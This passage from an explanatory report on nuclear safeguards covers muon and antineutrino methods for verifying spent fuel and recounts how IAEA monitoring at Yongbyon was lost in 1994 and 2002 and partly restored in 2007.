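Simulations have given much better results. Jonkmans, Anghel and colleagues (2012), in *Nuclear Waste Imaging and Spent Fuel Verification by Muon Tomography*, modelled a Canadian container with 384 small fuel bundles and counted the muons that passed straight through. With seven days of data, the loss of two bundles, which would hold only about 0.14 kg of plutonium-239, was detectable at five standard deviations. But the simulation assumed detectors that recorded every muon's path exactly and did not respond to other particles.

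Real detectors next to a cask also pick up its radiation. In early 2023 a European project called MUTOMCA tested two detectors, each with 183 tubes 4.5 metres long, at a store in Grafenrheinfeld, Germany. *Muon tomography for re-verification of spent fuel casks (the MUTOMCA project)* (Bonomi, Andreetto and colleagues, 2023) reports that software had to filter out an average of 11 stray signals from the cask in each recorded event. The trial lasted less than six weeks and covered one full cask and one with three dummy assemblies that contained no fuel rods.

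The results came out in 2025 and 2026. *MuTomCa*, a project page from BGZ, the company that runs the store, confirms that the measurements could identify the dummies. *Experimental results of muon tomography of spent nuclear fuel casks* (Andreetto et al., 2026), presented at a conference in June, reports that the images based on absorption distinguished fuel from dummies, but that the scattering images differed considerably in quality from those made with simulated data. The detectors could capture muons from only a limited range of directions, and the team was studying how much this affected the images.

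These dummies were relatively easy to recognise, because an assembly without rods lets far more muons through than one full of uranium. A diverter could make detection harder by using lead instead, or by removing only some of the rods. At the same conference, Pérez Prada (2026) estimated that detecting single rods requires a resolution of less than 2 millimetres, a goal that German researchers are still exploring in simulations.

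Inspectors do not yet routinely use any method of looking inside a closed cask. In 2026, Andreetto and colleagues still described muon imaging as a "potential candidate".

### Counting antineutrinos

Spent fuel emits particles called antineutrinos as it decays. Shielding has practically no effect on them, and for the same reason almost all of them pass through a detector undetected. After ten years, the detectable emission from spent fuel is about a hundred-thousandth of what the same fuel emitted in a running reactor, and nearly all of it comes from the decay of strontium-90.

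Brdar and colleagues calculated what a detector could establish at the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia if half the fuel disappeared from two casks holding 15 tonnes of uranium each. They gave the expected number of detections per year as:

N = 5.17 × M × U × (10/d)²

M is the mass of the detector in tonnes, U is the mass of uranium in tonnes, and d is the distance between them in metres. For a 20-tonne detector 20 metres away, the missing 15 tonnes would mean 388 fewer detections in a year. Surry's reactors, about a kilometre away, would produce about 37,300 detections in the same year. Sorting the detections by energy helps distinguish the two sources, because most antineutrinos from a reactor have more energy than those from old fuel.

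Brdar and colleagues found that establishing the loss at 90 per cent confidence would take 20 to 80 tonne-years of measurement within about 50 metres of the casks, depending on the detector's position. Twenty tonne-years means a 20-tonne detector running for a year. The missing fuel would contain about 150 kg of plutonium, or 19 significant quantities, so the method would be slow to detect even a very large theft. The calculation leaves out false signals from cosmic rays and natural radioactivity. In a common type of existing detector, placed above ground, false signals would outnumber real ones by between 10 and 10,000 to one. Prototypes have reduced the problem, and the researchers assumed that further progress would solve it.

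A smaller detector of a different kind does not avoid the difficulty. Stringer, Erlandson and colleagues (2023), in *Neutrino-based safeguards of CANDU spent fuel using superconducting detectors*, found that a 1 kg superconducting device would need an unfeasibly long time to detect that one basket of fuel was missing from a large Canadian storage container.

Experiments have since shown that antineutrinos from spent fuel are at least measurable. In *First Measurement of Neutrino Emissions from Spent Nuclear Fuel*, Abrahão, Almazan and colleagues (2025) used 17.2 days of data from 2017, when both reactors at the Chooz plant in France were off. Their underground detector, 400 metres from the reactors, recorded 106 ± 18 antineutrinos. Their model attributed 44 per cent of the expected signal to fuel in the cooling pools and the rest to fuel still in the reactors. But more than 90 per cent of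 the signal in the measured energy range came from isotopes that largely disappear within a few years, so fuel old enough for a dry cask would be much harder to detect.

### The last check before burial

Finland and Sweden plan to seal their spent fuel in iron and copper canisters and bury it permanently in repositories. An IAEA safeguards agreement allows safeguards to end when nuclear material becomes "practically irrecoverable", and buried fuel may meet that condition. Inspectors therefore need to settle any doubt about a canister's contents before it goes underground.

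In Finland, specialists measure assemblies while they are still in the pool. One instrument, PGET, uses gamma rays to image the rods in cross-section. Rimppi's *Non Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel* reports that 155 assemblies were measured between 2017 and 2025. If continuity of knowledge is lost on the way to the encapsulation plant, where workers put the fuel into canisters, inspectors can check the fuel again with a PGET instrument at the plant.

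Muons might allow another check of a cask's contents. Poulson and colleagues simulated a 24-hour scan of a canister with 12 assemblies. A missing assembly was obvious, and so was one with half its rods gone. A lead dummy was harder to find, because lead deflects muons only slightly more than uranium oxide does. It stood out by five standard deviations only when the researchers turned the canister by 90 degrees halfway through the scan and fitted the data to a model of its contents.

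Once the canister is buried, inspectors cannot practically repeat any of these measurements. Brdar and colleagues considered antineutrino detectors for the proposed US repository at Yucca Mountain, designed for 70,000 tonnes of uranium, and concluded that even a thousand-tonne detector could register only a catastrophic disruption of the site. Inspectors could still use seals and surveillance to look for signs of someone reopening the repository. To know what was in a particular canister, they would have to rely on the last measurement before burial and an unbroken record from then on.

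## Yongbyon 1994: the refuelling that destroyed evidence of past operation

In 1994, North Korea unloaded some 8,000 fuel rods from a reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 km north of Pyongyang. It put nearly all of them in storage ponds under IAEA surveillance, but the way it unloaded them destroyed the best evidence of whether the reactor had produced an earlier, undeclared batch of plutonium.

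### Samples that contradicted the declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In its initial report that May, meant to provide the baseline, it declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, at a plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It declared about 90 grams, roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity, and said the plutonium came from damaged fuel rods out of a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core that had started up in 1986. People usually call this the 5-megawatt reactor, after its electrical output, although it produces 20 to 30 megawatts of heat.

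Inspectors sampled the plutonium, the waste and the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handled the purified metal. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how the results conflicted with North Korea's declaration. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium-241, which reprocessing removes, so the americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. The glove-box samples indicated separate reprocessing campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Plutonium-240's share of the plutonium also differed between the product and the waste, although it should have been the same if both came from the same rods. The IAEA calculated that the reprocessed fuel had spent longer in the reactor or run at higher power than North Korea claimed.

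North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements.

The samples were good evidence of undeclared reprocessing but gave little indication of its scale. The extra fuel could have come from a small research reactor on the same site, which would have yielded a few tens of grams of plutonium at most, or from the 5-megawatt reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gave the undeclared amount only as "grams or kilograms".

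The larger figure was possible because the reactor had stood idle for about 70 days in 1989. Albright estimated that operators could have removed between half and all of the fuel in that time, and that this fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kg of plutonium. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013) puts the plutonium in the whole core at 8.8 kg.

In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites it believed held reprocessing waste. North Korea called them military sites, refused, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but argued that this gave it a "unique status" in which it had to allow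 only the inspections needed for continuity of safeguards. The IAEA answered that the whole safeguards agreement still applied.

### What the rods could have shown

The IAEA wanted to know whether the fuel in the reactor was the original load from 1986 or a replacement from 1989. It could tell from the fuel's burn-up, the energy produced per tonne, which rises as the reactor runs.

Average burn-up alone could not have shown whether the core was replaced during the 1989 shutdown. North Korea declared that the reactor had run at about 8 megawatts of heat between that shutdown and the first inspection, but Christensen and colleagues calculated that a fresh core run at up to 18 megawatts would have reached the same burn-up by 1992. Operating records could not settle the question either. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, warned that a state could invent a consistent set of records showing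 that a refuelled reactor had never been refuelled.

The pattern of burn-up across the core was much harder to fake. The rods were stacked up to ten high in 812 channels, and those near the centre burned several times faster than those at the edge. A rod with moderate burn-up might have spent eight years near the edge or five years closer to the centre. Inspectors could tell which only if they knew the rod's position in the core.

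North Korea said it had replaced only a few hundred damaged rods. If so, the replacements should have had noticeably lower burn-up than the rods around them. If operators had replaced the whole core at once, burn-up would have changed smoothly across the core, without these abrupt drops. If they had replaced only part of the core, but more than North Korea declared, the drops would have appeared in many more places than the declaration indicated.

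Inspectors would have needed about 300 rods from known positions to map this pattern. They could have estimated each rod's burn-up from the gamma rays of caesium-137, which builds up as fuel is used. A specialist at Los Alamos told Christensen and colleagues that the error would be under 5 per cent with good calibration data. The measurements could have waited months or years, but someone had to record each rod's position as it came out. In February 1993, more than a year before the refuelling, the IAEA told North Korea that inspectors would have to select certain rods, keep them separate and secure them.

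### Three weeks in May

On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the IAEA that it had already begun unloading the reactor. The agency called this a serious violation, sent inspectors and asked for a pause, which North Korea refused. On 27 May Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, reported that almost half the fuel was out and that the chance to secure the right rods would be gone "within days", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994).

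North Korea had said that unloading would take two months. Albright reports that it took less than one, because operators worked around the clock and used a second machine that had arrived a few weeks before.

North Korea offered an alternative, which the IAEA's *Communications Dated 27 and 28 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994) reproduces. Operators would put 40 rods from four channels into each basket and record the channels and the basket's place in the pond. Inspectors could later measure gamma rays at both ends of every rod, compare the readings with the calculated distribution of neutrons along each channel, and work out where the rod had been in the reactor.

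The IAEA rejected this proposal because it relied on operators' records that nobody could verify and would not allow inspectors to reconstruct the arrangement of the core. Pak (1994) disputed both points in *Letter dated 6 June 1994 from the Permanent Representative*, saying that inspectors confirmed the records every day and that experiments had proved the method. But the proposal was partly circular, because it inferred a rod's position from its radioactivity, and inspectors needed to know the position independently to interpret the radioactivity. If operators had replaced a rod in 1989, the new rod would have had an unusually low reading, and the method could have assigned it to a part of the channel where low readings were normal.

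The IAEA proposed three other options and found no technical or safety reason to reject any of them. North Korea turned them down on 2 June, and the agency declared the same day that the opportunity was lost. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) called the situation "irreversible".

Christensen and colleagues think that the operators deliberately erased evidence of the rods' positions. The operators worked quickly and refused workable alternatives, which supports that view but does not prove that North Korea had replaced the core in 1989. North Korea was also negotiating with the United States, and uncertainty about its plutonium strengthened its bargaining position.

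Inspectors knew much more about what happened to the fuel after it left the reactor. Cameras watched the reactor hall and the storage building, and a counter registered rods on their way to the ponds. The IAEA was "reasonably confident" that nobody had diverted any of the discharged fuel. Albright estimated that the fuel contained 25 ± 8 kg of plutonium. Under a deal with the United States later in 1994, the rods went into sealed storage, where they stayed under IAEA surveillance until 2002.

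The IAEA had more success with another gap at the same site. Between February 1993 and March 1994, cameras at the Radiochemical Laboratory stopped for certain periods, and inspectors later found broken seals. They took samples and mapped gamma radiation at selected points in the plant. By September 1994 they had found no sign that North Korea had reprocessed recently irradiated fuel during the gap. Inspectors could still check for this because reprocessing leaves radioactive traces in the equipment.

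### Waste and graphite

Reprocessing waste is one remaining source of evidence about 1989. It contains most of the fission products from the fuel, and their quantity indicates how much fuel went through the plant. But inspectors have to find all the waste and take samples, which North Korea was still disputing in 2008. If operators have mixed waste from several campaigns, the samples are also harder to interpret.

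The reactor's graphite is harder to remove or replace. It has been there since 1986 and has absorbed neutrons from every load of fuel. Fetter proposed measuring the long-lived radioactive atoms that neutrons create in such permanent parts. He expected this to give total plutonium production to within about 10 per cent.

A later version of the method uses stable impurities in the graphite. Neutrons use up boron-10 much faster than boron-11 and convert some titanium-48 into titanium-49, so the changes in isotope ratios show how many neutrons passed through each point. Inspectors would measure these ratios in samples drilled from a few hundred places and calculate the total plutonium the reactor had made. Christensen and colleagues report that a trial at a British reactor achieved an accuracy of 1 to 5 per cent.

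At Yongbyon in 1994, an estimate of the reactor's total plutonium production accurate to 5 per cent would have been enough to show whether there had been an earlier full core. The discharged fuel was estimated to contain 27.7 kg of plutonium, so the reactor had made either about that much or, if there had been an earlier full core, 36.5 kg. An error of 5 per cent on the larger figure is 1.8 kg, far less than the 8.8 kg difference between the two.

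The graphite evidence becomes less precise each time the reactor runs. Christensen and colleagues list two later cores, with 14.6 and 12.3 kg of plutonium, which would bring the total to 63.4 kg. A 5 per cent error in that total is 3.2 kg. Because the graphite gives only the total, without dates, inspectors also have to know how much the later cores produced so they can subtract it. Sampling the graphite requires North Korea to let inspectors drill into the core.

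### Measuring a reactor from outside

Christensen and colleagues chose Yongbyon to test whether antineutrino detectors could have prevented the loss. The number of antineutrinos a reactor emits rises with its power, and their energies depend on which isotopes are fissioning. Plutonium-239 produces about a third fewer detectable antineutrinos per fission than uranium-235, and their average energy is about 5 per cent lower. A detector can therefore estimate the reactor's power and the amount of plutonium in its core at the same time.

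The researchers simulated several types of reactor and found that a single formula gave the uncertainty in the plutonium measurement to within a few per cent:

δm = 1.94 × γ × L × √(P / (M × t))

Here δm is one standard deviation in kilograms, L the distance to the core in metres, P the reactor's heat output in megawatts, M the detector's mass in tonnes and t the measuring time in days. The factor γ depends on the reactor type. For a 5-tonne detector 15 metres away, 90 days of measurement give these results:

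| Reactor | Heat output | γ | Uncertainty in plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactor, highly enriched uranium | 8 MW | 0.064 | 0.2 kg |
| The same, with natural uranium added to make plutonium | 8 MW | 0.337 | 1.3 kg |
| Heavy-water reactor, natural uranium | 40 MW | 0.299 | 2.6 kg |
| Ordinary power reactor, low enriched uranium | 3,000 MW | 0.108 | 8 kg |
| Graphite reactor, natural uranium | 20 MW | 2.889 | 18 kg |

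Detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium at 90 per cent confidence requires an uncertainty of just under 5 kg. Measurements at large power reactors are not precise enough because the signal from 8 kg is small compared with the total. Results are worst for the Yongbyon type because relatively few neutrons pass through its fuel, so each kilogram of plutonium undergoes fewer fissions. A good model of how the fuel changes over time roughly halves the error for that type. The detector could not reliably reveal whether natural uranium had been added to the research reactor, so inspectors would have to check this another way.

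Christensen and colleagues calculated how well a 5-tonne detector in each of several places at Yongbyon would have measured the 8.8 kg of plutonium removed in 1989.

| Detector | Uncertainty in plutonium removed |
|---|---|
| 20 metres from the reactor, running since 1986 | 2.1 kg |
| The same place, but installed after the first inspection in 1992 | 9.5 kg |
| At the research reactor 1.2 km away, already running in 1989 | 2.6 kg |
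| 25 metres from the reprocessing waste, for a year | 1.7 kg |

A detector installed at the reactor in 1992 would have come too late to distinguish an original core from a replacement, because by then both would have had the same power and burn-up. Even the 2.1 kg uncertainty in the first row depends on an unbroken record of the reactor's power, and without that record it rises to 6.7 kg.

The last two options are weaker than they look. The detector near the waste would have registered about nine antineutrinos a year from it, among hundreds or thousands of times as many false signals, mainly from cosmic rays. The researchers acknowledged that no detector in the 1990s or in 2013 could filter out so many. They also assumed that they knew where the waste was, and that North Korea would have accepted the detectors and not tried to defeat them.

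The method suits some other reactors better. *Antineutrino monitoring for the Iranian heavy water reactor* (Christensen, Huber and colleagues, 2014) models the unfinished 40-megawatt reactor at Arak. In its scenario, inspectors briefly lose access and return to find the reactor running at full power. While they were away, operators might have swapped a core containing 8 kg of plutonium for fresh fuel. A detector of 10 to 15 tonnes, 17.5 metres from the core, would reveal the swap within about seven days at 90 per cent confidence. In 90 days it could detect the removal of as little as 1.9 kg of plutonium.

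If the reactor was still shut down, the detector could look for the weaker emission from long-lived fission products. If it started within a month of the shutdown, it could confirm within another 30 days that the used core was still there. The detector would not have to be in place before the gap, but inspectors would need prompt access. The longer they stayed away, the more closely a replacement core's emission would come to match the original's, or the fainter the emission from an idle core would become. In 2014 the method still needed sturdier detectors, better rejection of false signals and more accurate data on what reactors emit.

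## Yongbyon 2002: seals cut, cameras disabled and inspectors expelled

In December 2002 North Korea cut the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon, disabled its cameras and sent its inspectors home. According to a US statement carried by USINFO (2003), no country had unilaterally disabled the agency's equipment before. The inspectors watched this happen, so they knew the equipment had been interfered with, but they could not find out what North Korea did next with the 8,000 spent fuel rods it had unloaded in 1994.

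### What inspectors monitored during the freeze

Under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea stopped work on the 5-megawatt reactor, the factory that made its fuel, the Radiochemical Laboratory and two larger, unfinished reactors. In return it received heavy fuel oil. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records that inspectors stayed in the country continuously to check this freeze. They never got the access needed to establish whether North Korea's 1992 declaration was complete.

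Inspectors worked in pairs, usually for two weeks at a time. The IAEA recalled in January 2003 that the inspectors normally told the North Koreans the evening before which plants they would visit, but also made surprise inspections within an hour. Fifteen cameras ran around the clock.

The spent fuel mattered most, because it contained roughly 28 kg of plutonium. The rods had corroded in their pond, so American contractors and North Korean staff packed them into 400 steel cans, about 20 to a can, and filled the cans with a gas that slowed further corrosion. The Los Alamos scientist Siegfried Hecker reported in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (2004) that they finished in June 2000. The cans went back into the pond in racks that the IAEA sealed.

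The IAEA knew how many rods were in each numbered can but had little to identify individual rods. Wolfsthal (2003), in *Getting Back to Go*, explains that North Korea let inspectors weigh the rods and take a basic gamma reading, which showed that each was made of uranium metal and had been in a reactor. It refused to allow detailed gamma spectra, which would have helped show how long each rod had been there. The refusal protected whatever North Korea was hiding about 1989 and left inspectors without detailed measurements they could use to identify the rods if the seals failed.

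### December 2002, day by day

In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea denied having one. The IAEA's board demanded an explanation on 29 November, and the fuel oil deliveries stopped.

On 12 December Ri Je Son, the head of North Korea's atomic energy department, asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras from all North Korean nuclear facilities. Ri (2002) called this a response to the "complete collapse" of the Agreed Framework and said North Korea needed the plants to generate power. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, replied that the equipment had to stay and offered talks on moving from a freeze to ordinary safeguards on working plants. Two days later Ri answered that the freeze was a matter between North Korea and the United States. That was a fair description of the freeze, but the 1992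 safeguards agreement also required the IAEA to monitor the nuclear material, whether or not the plants were running.

| Date | What North Korea did | What the evidence could still support |
|---|---|---|
| 12–20 December | Asked for the equipment to go, then said it would act alone | All the sealed material was in place and the frozen plants were idle |
| 21 December | Cut most seals and disabled cameras at the reactor; removed the equipment guarding 20 damaged spent rods in dry storage | The canned fuel was still in the pond and the reprocessing plant was still idle |
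| 22 December | Cut all seals and disabled all cameras at the pond | The canned fuel had been in place until that day |
| 23 December | Cut seals on uranium scrap and equipment at the fuel factory | The stock there had been intact until that day |
| 23–24 December | Removed seals and disabled cameras at the reprocessing plant | The plant had not processed any of the canned fuel so far |
| 27 December | Ordered the inspectors out | Only what two inspectors could see for themselves |
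| 31 December | The last two inspectors left | Nothing about any later date |

On 21 December the IAEA sent North Korea a list of the equipment that had to stay in place, but North Korea ignored it. On 26 December the IAEA asked to reinstall everything on the list and got no answer.

The inspectors took home the cut seals and the recordings from all 15 cameras, which North Korean staff had covered and turned to the wall. With this evidence, the IAEA could date the start of the gap in monitoring at each plant to within a day or so and check that nobody had tampered with the fuel before then.

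The IAEA still had no evidence that North Korea had diverted anything. On 30 December ElBaradei reported that the agency was "unable to verify" that there had been no diversion, wording very close to that of paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement. He wrote that to restore continuity of knowledge, North Korea would have to let inspectors put the seals and cameras back at the reactor, the pond and the reprocessing plant, and measure the nuclear material again.

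The board repeated its demands on 6 January 2003. Four days later North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It accused the United States of a "hostile policy" and of manipulating the IAEA, according to Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003). On 12 February the board found North Korea in further non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The vote, recorded in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003), was 31 to none, with Cuba and Russia abstaining. Russia wanted North Korea and the United States to hold direct talks first.

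North Korea's need for electricity can explain only some of these actions. The reactor supplied heat and power to the local town, as its operators told Hecker a year later. But a reprocessing plant generates no power, and the IAEA (2002) pointed out that North Korea then had no peaceful use for plutonium. In its letter of 27 December, North Korea said it was preparing the plant to handle spent fuel from its future power stations, although these were years from completion.

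Kim Gye Gwan, a vice foreign minister, gave Hecker's delegation another reason in January 2004. He said that reprocessing was "the only way to keep the spent fuel rods safe", and that North Korea had later decided to use the plutonium for weapons because of American hostility. The safety argument had some basis, since this type of fuel does not store well and North Korean staff said that about half the cans had leaked.

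### How much warning the tampering gave

The IAEA aims to detect diversion of plutonium in spent fuel within three months. At Yongbyon, it knew on the first day that North Korea was disabling the safeguards, before there was any sign that the fuel had moved.

North Korea needed more time to make use of the fuel. Wolfsthal estimated that its technicians could safely empty at most 8 to 10 cans a day, and perhaps only a quarter of that, because some equipment was in poor condition. Each can held about 70 grams of plutonium, so they needed to empty 115 cans to collect a significant quantity (8 kg). That would have taken 12 to 15 days at the fastest rate. The last inspectors left nine days after North Korea cut the seals at the pond, by which time it could have unloaded about 6 kg of plutonium at most.

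Reprocessing took longer still. North Korean officials told Hecker that they had processed all the rods between mid-January and the end of June 2003. *Is North Korea's reprocessing facility operating?* (Zhang, 2009) reports that on another occasion they said it had taken less than four months. If they worked at a steady pace from mid-January, they would have separated the first 8 kg after five to seven weeks, between mid-February and early March.

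By North Korea's own account, reprocessing had been under way for about four weeks when the board reported the case to the Security Council, and the first significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, had probably not yet been separated. Because of the seals and cameras, other governments had roughly two months to respond between the first cut seal and that point. The IAEA itself could only report what it knew and ask to return.

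### Seven rods out of 8,000

Suppose North Korea had readmitted the inspectors in early January and told them that all 8,000 rods were still in the pond. With 28 kg of plutonium among them, each rod held about 3.5 grams. A diverter would have had to take 2,286 rods to get 8 kg, or 28.6 per cent of the stock, so a rod chosen at random would have had a 71.4 per cent chance of being one of the originals. The chance of choosing seven originals in a row is:

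0.714⁷ = 0.095

Seven random checks would therefore have detected the diversion about nine times in ten. The IAEA's usual sampling formula gives nine checks, because it overestimates the number needed when a large share of the items is missing. Inspectors would have needed 15 checks to detect the loss of 4 kg. Albright and Brannan (2006), in *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2006*, assume that one weapon takes 4 to 5 kg.

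A small number of checks is enough because each rod held so little plutonium that a diverter would have had to remove thousands of heavy, radioactive rods.

The calculation assumes that inspectors could recognise a substitute. A rod of fresh uranium would have had the right weight but emitted too little radiation. A rod from a later reactor load could have passed both tests, although North Korea had no such rods until the reactor had been running again for some time. Wolfsthal thought that inspectors would also have to rely on circumstantial evidence, because the IAEA had no detailed record of each rod. Such evidence could include disturbed silt on top of the cans, damaged bolts, a change in the gas inside, or sediment that had escaped from an opened can. Even if every can looked untouched, he expected full re-verification to take months or years.

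Reprocessing destroys the fuel rods that inspectors would sample. Operators chop them up, dissolve them in nitric acid and separate the plutonium from the uranium and the waste. Fifty tonnes of fuel yields up to 28 kg of plutonium. As metal, at the density North Korean staff quoted to Hecker, that would fill less than two litres. Inspectors can measure whatever plutonium the state shows them, but no random sample of it can reveal a second container elsewhere.

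Inspectors could still try to draw up a material balance. Wolfsthal suggested adding up the undissolved fuel, the material still inside the reprocessing plant, and the plutonium and waste that had come out, then comparing the total with the known contents of the pond. But nobody had monitored the plant from the start of the campaign, and inspectors would have had to trace its pipes and find all its waste. North Korea told Hecker that it had mixed the new waste with the waste from 1990. If so, the 2003 campaign also damaged some of the remaining evidence about the plutonium North Korea may have made before 1992.

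### Smoke, steam and krypton

After December 2002, outsiders had to judge from a distance whether North Korea was reprocessing the fuel. In January 2003, American spy satellites saw trucks at Yongbyon that appeared to be moving fuel rods. The trucks could have been taking spent fuel to the reprocessing plant or fresh fuel to the reactor. *Yongbyon (Nyongbyon) Radiochemical Laboratory*, a page on GlobalSecurity.org, describes commercial images from 15 and 28 January that show smoke from the coal-fired plant supplying the reprocessing building and steam from the line between them. The smoke and steam suggested that North Korea was preparing the building for use.

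North Korea claimed in April 2003 that it had finished reprocessing its spent fuel rods, but few people believed it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). It repeated the claim to the United States in July. PBS NewsHour's *South Korea Accuses North of Working to Produce Nuclear Weapons* (2003) reports that South Korean intelligence thought at the time that the North had reprocessed only "a small number" of rods. Some American officials suspected a bluff because their satellites had detected no activity at Yongbyon, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Secret nuclear plant detected in North Korea* (2003).

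That was weak evidence of a bluff. Writing about the same plant in 2009, Zhang argued that its stack gases are invisible, that separating plutonium needs little steam, and that wind can quickly disperse thin smoke. A clear satellite image can show that a boiler is running, but the absence of smoke is little evidence that nobody is dissolving fuel inside.

Krypton-85 should have been a better sign. This radioactive gas stays trapped in spent fuel until somebody cuts the rods open, and it is hard to filter out because it hardly reacts with anything. Sanger and Shanker (2003), in *North Korea Hides New Nuclear Site, Evidence Suggests*, reported that sensors on North Korea's borders had detected raised levels of the gas. But computer models of the wind appeared to rule out Yongbyon as the source, so officials suspected a second, hidden plant. One called the evidence "very worrisome, but still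 not conclusive".

Later research casts doubt on how much those sensors could detect. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, modelled Yongbyon separating 8 kg of plutonium every two months, slightly slower than North Korea's claimed pace in 2003. Sensors in Pyongyang would detect krypton-85 on only about 15 per cent of the days when the plant released the gas, and sensors outside the country would probably miss it. The 1994 fuel was also a weak source because more than 40 per cent of its krypton-85, which has a half-life of 10.8 years, had decayed by 2003.

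If the border readings were real, the krypton may have come from a hidden plant, an unusually large release at Yongbyon, or reprocessing in another country, since large foreign plants also make background krypton levels fluctuate. The readings could not show which source was responsible. Three years later, Albright and Brannan attributed the reprocessing to the known plant at Yongbyon.

### The empty pond

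On 8 January 2004 North Korea showed Hecker and four other Americans around Yongbyon. The visit was unofficial, and both sides stressed that it was not an inspection. Hecker thought the North Koreans had invited them because the United States did not believe their claims about the fuel.

At the pond, many cans were missing and many others were open. Some were still closed, so the staff let Hecker pick one at random and had it opened under water, and it was empty. The North Koreans could not have known which can he would choose, and the empty can, together with the open and missing ones, convinced him that the rods were gone. A single can is weak evidence by itself, because if half the closed cans had still held rods, he would have had an even chance of picking an empty one.

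The rods were gone, but Hecker could not rule out that North Korea had moved them to another store, although he thought this would have been a serious health and safety hazard. He asked to see the building where fuel enters the reprocessing plant, but his hosts said it was unavailable because nobody was working there.

In the reprocessing plant, Hecker saw equipment in good repair and met staff who answered his technical questions well. They said they could process 375 kg of uranium a day. At that rate, 50 tonnes would take 133 days, which fits within the campaign they described. He concluded that they were able to do what they claimed, but he could not tell whether the plant had run in the first half of 2003.

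The staff then brought out two glass jars, which they said held 150 grams of plutonium oxalate, a green powder, and 200 grams of plutonium metal. Hecker held the jar of metal in a gloved hand and found it heavy and slightly warm, although the building was cold. A radiation detector also registered a count near the box. These observations were consistent with plutonium but did not prove it. A few simple tests could have identified the metal, and measuring its americium could have shown when it was last purified, but he had no instruments for either. Even a positive result would have accounted for only 200 grams out of 28 kg.

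### Estimates of the separated plutonium

By mid-2006 Albright and Brannan estimated that the rods had contained 27 to 29 kg of plutonium and that North Korea had separated 20 to 28 kg of it in 2003 and 2004. For the upper figure, they assumed that it had processed every rod and lost very little plutonium. They based the lower figure on their confidence that it had processed at least most of the rods. Their sources were North Korean statements, commercial satellite images and conversations with officials and experts in the United States, Japan and South Korea. They noted that nobody had independently verified North Korea's claim to have processed all the rods.

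A year earlier, the Institute for Science and International Security's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2005* (2005) had estimated North Korea's total stock of separated plutonium at 15 to 38 kg. That range was wider partly because it also covered any plutonium from before the freeze, which Albright and Brannan estimated at zero to 10 kg.

The 2006 range for the canned fuel alone is 8 kg wide, or one significant quantity. While the rods were under seal, inspectors could have ruled out a loss of that size with good confidence by opening a few cans. Three years after the seals came off, the same amount was within the margin of error of a careful outside estimate.

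## Yongbyon 2007 to 2009: inspectors return, are expelled again, and watch from outside

IAEA inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007, four and a half years after North Korea had cut their seals and expelled them. With new cameras and seals, they could check that the plants stayed shut. They had no mandate to find out how much plutonium North Korea had separated since 2002, and an American attempt to reconstruct that history from documents ended in a dispute over samples. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009, and the IAEA has had to monitor the site from outside the country ever since.

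### Shut plants under watch

North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Four months later, in talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, it agreed to shut and seal the Yongbyon plants and readmit the IAEA. The other countries agreed to send fuel oil. An IAEA team arrived on 14 July 2007 and within three days confirmed that five plants were shut. These were the fuel factory, the 5-megawatt reactor, the Radiochemical Laboratory (the reprocessing plant) and two larger, unfinished reactors.

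The inspectors worked under a special arrangement. According to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011), it covered neither accountancy nor the verification of nuclear material.

The arrangement let inspectors start work while governments left open whether North Korea was still in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée (RPDC)* (2008) sets out the view of ElBaradei, still its director general. If North Korea was still in the treaty, it had to declare all its nuclear material, and the IAEA had to check the declaration. If it had left, only an older agreement applied, covering a small research reactor at Yongbyon and its fuel. The arrangement left out that reactor, which inspectors had last visited on 19 December 2002.

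The IAEA's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* estimates the initial costs at €1.7 million for 2007 and €2.2 million for 2008. The money was for staff, logistics, and new cameras, seals and other equipment. The IAEA's budget covered none of it, so the European Union, Japan and the United States paid or promised to pay.

The inspectors now had a good record of activity at these plants. When North Korean workers began unloading the reactor, the IAEA measured each spent rod before it went into the pond. By August 2008 more than half the rods were out. Siegfried Hecker, who had seen the empty pond in 2004, returned in February 2008 and estimated that the reactor's full load held 10 to 12 kg of plutonium. His report, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008), describes gamma and neutron detectors from Los Alamos that tracked the rods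 as they left the reactor.

North Korea had already separated plutonium from the 8,000 rods from the freeze, and had reportedly reprocessed a further 8,000 between June and October 2005. Inspectors found new equipment in the Radiochemical Laboratory for turning plutonium oxide into metal. North Korea told them that any further work on the metal took place elsewhere, and never gave them access to that work.

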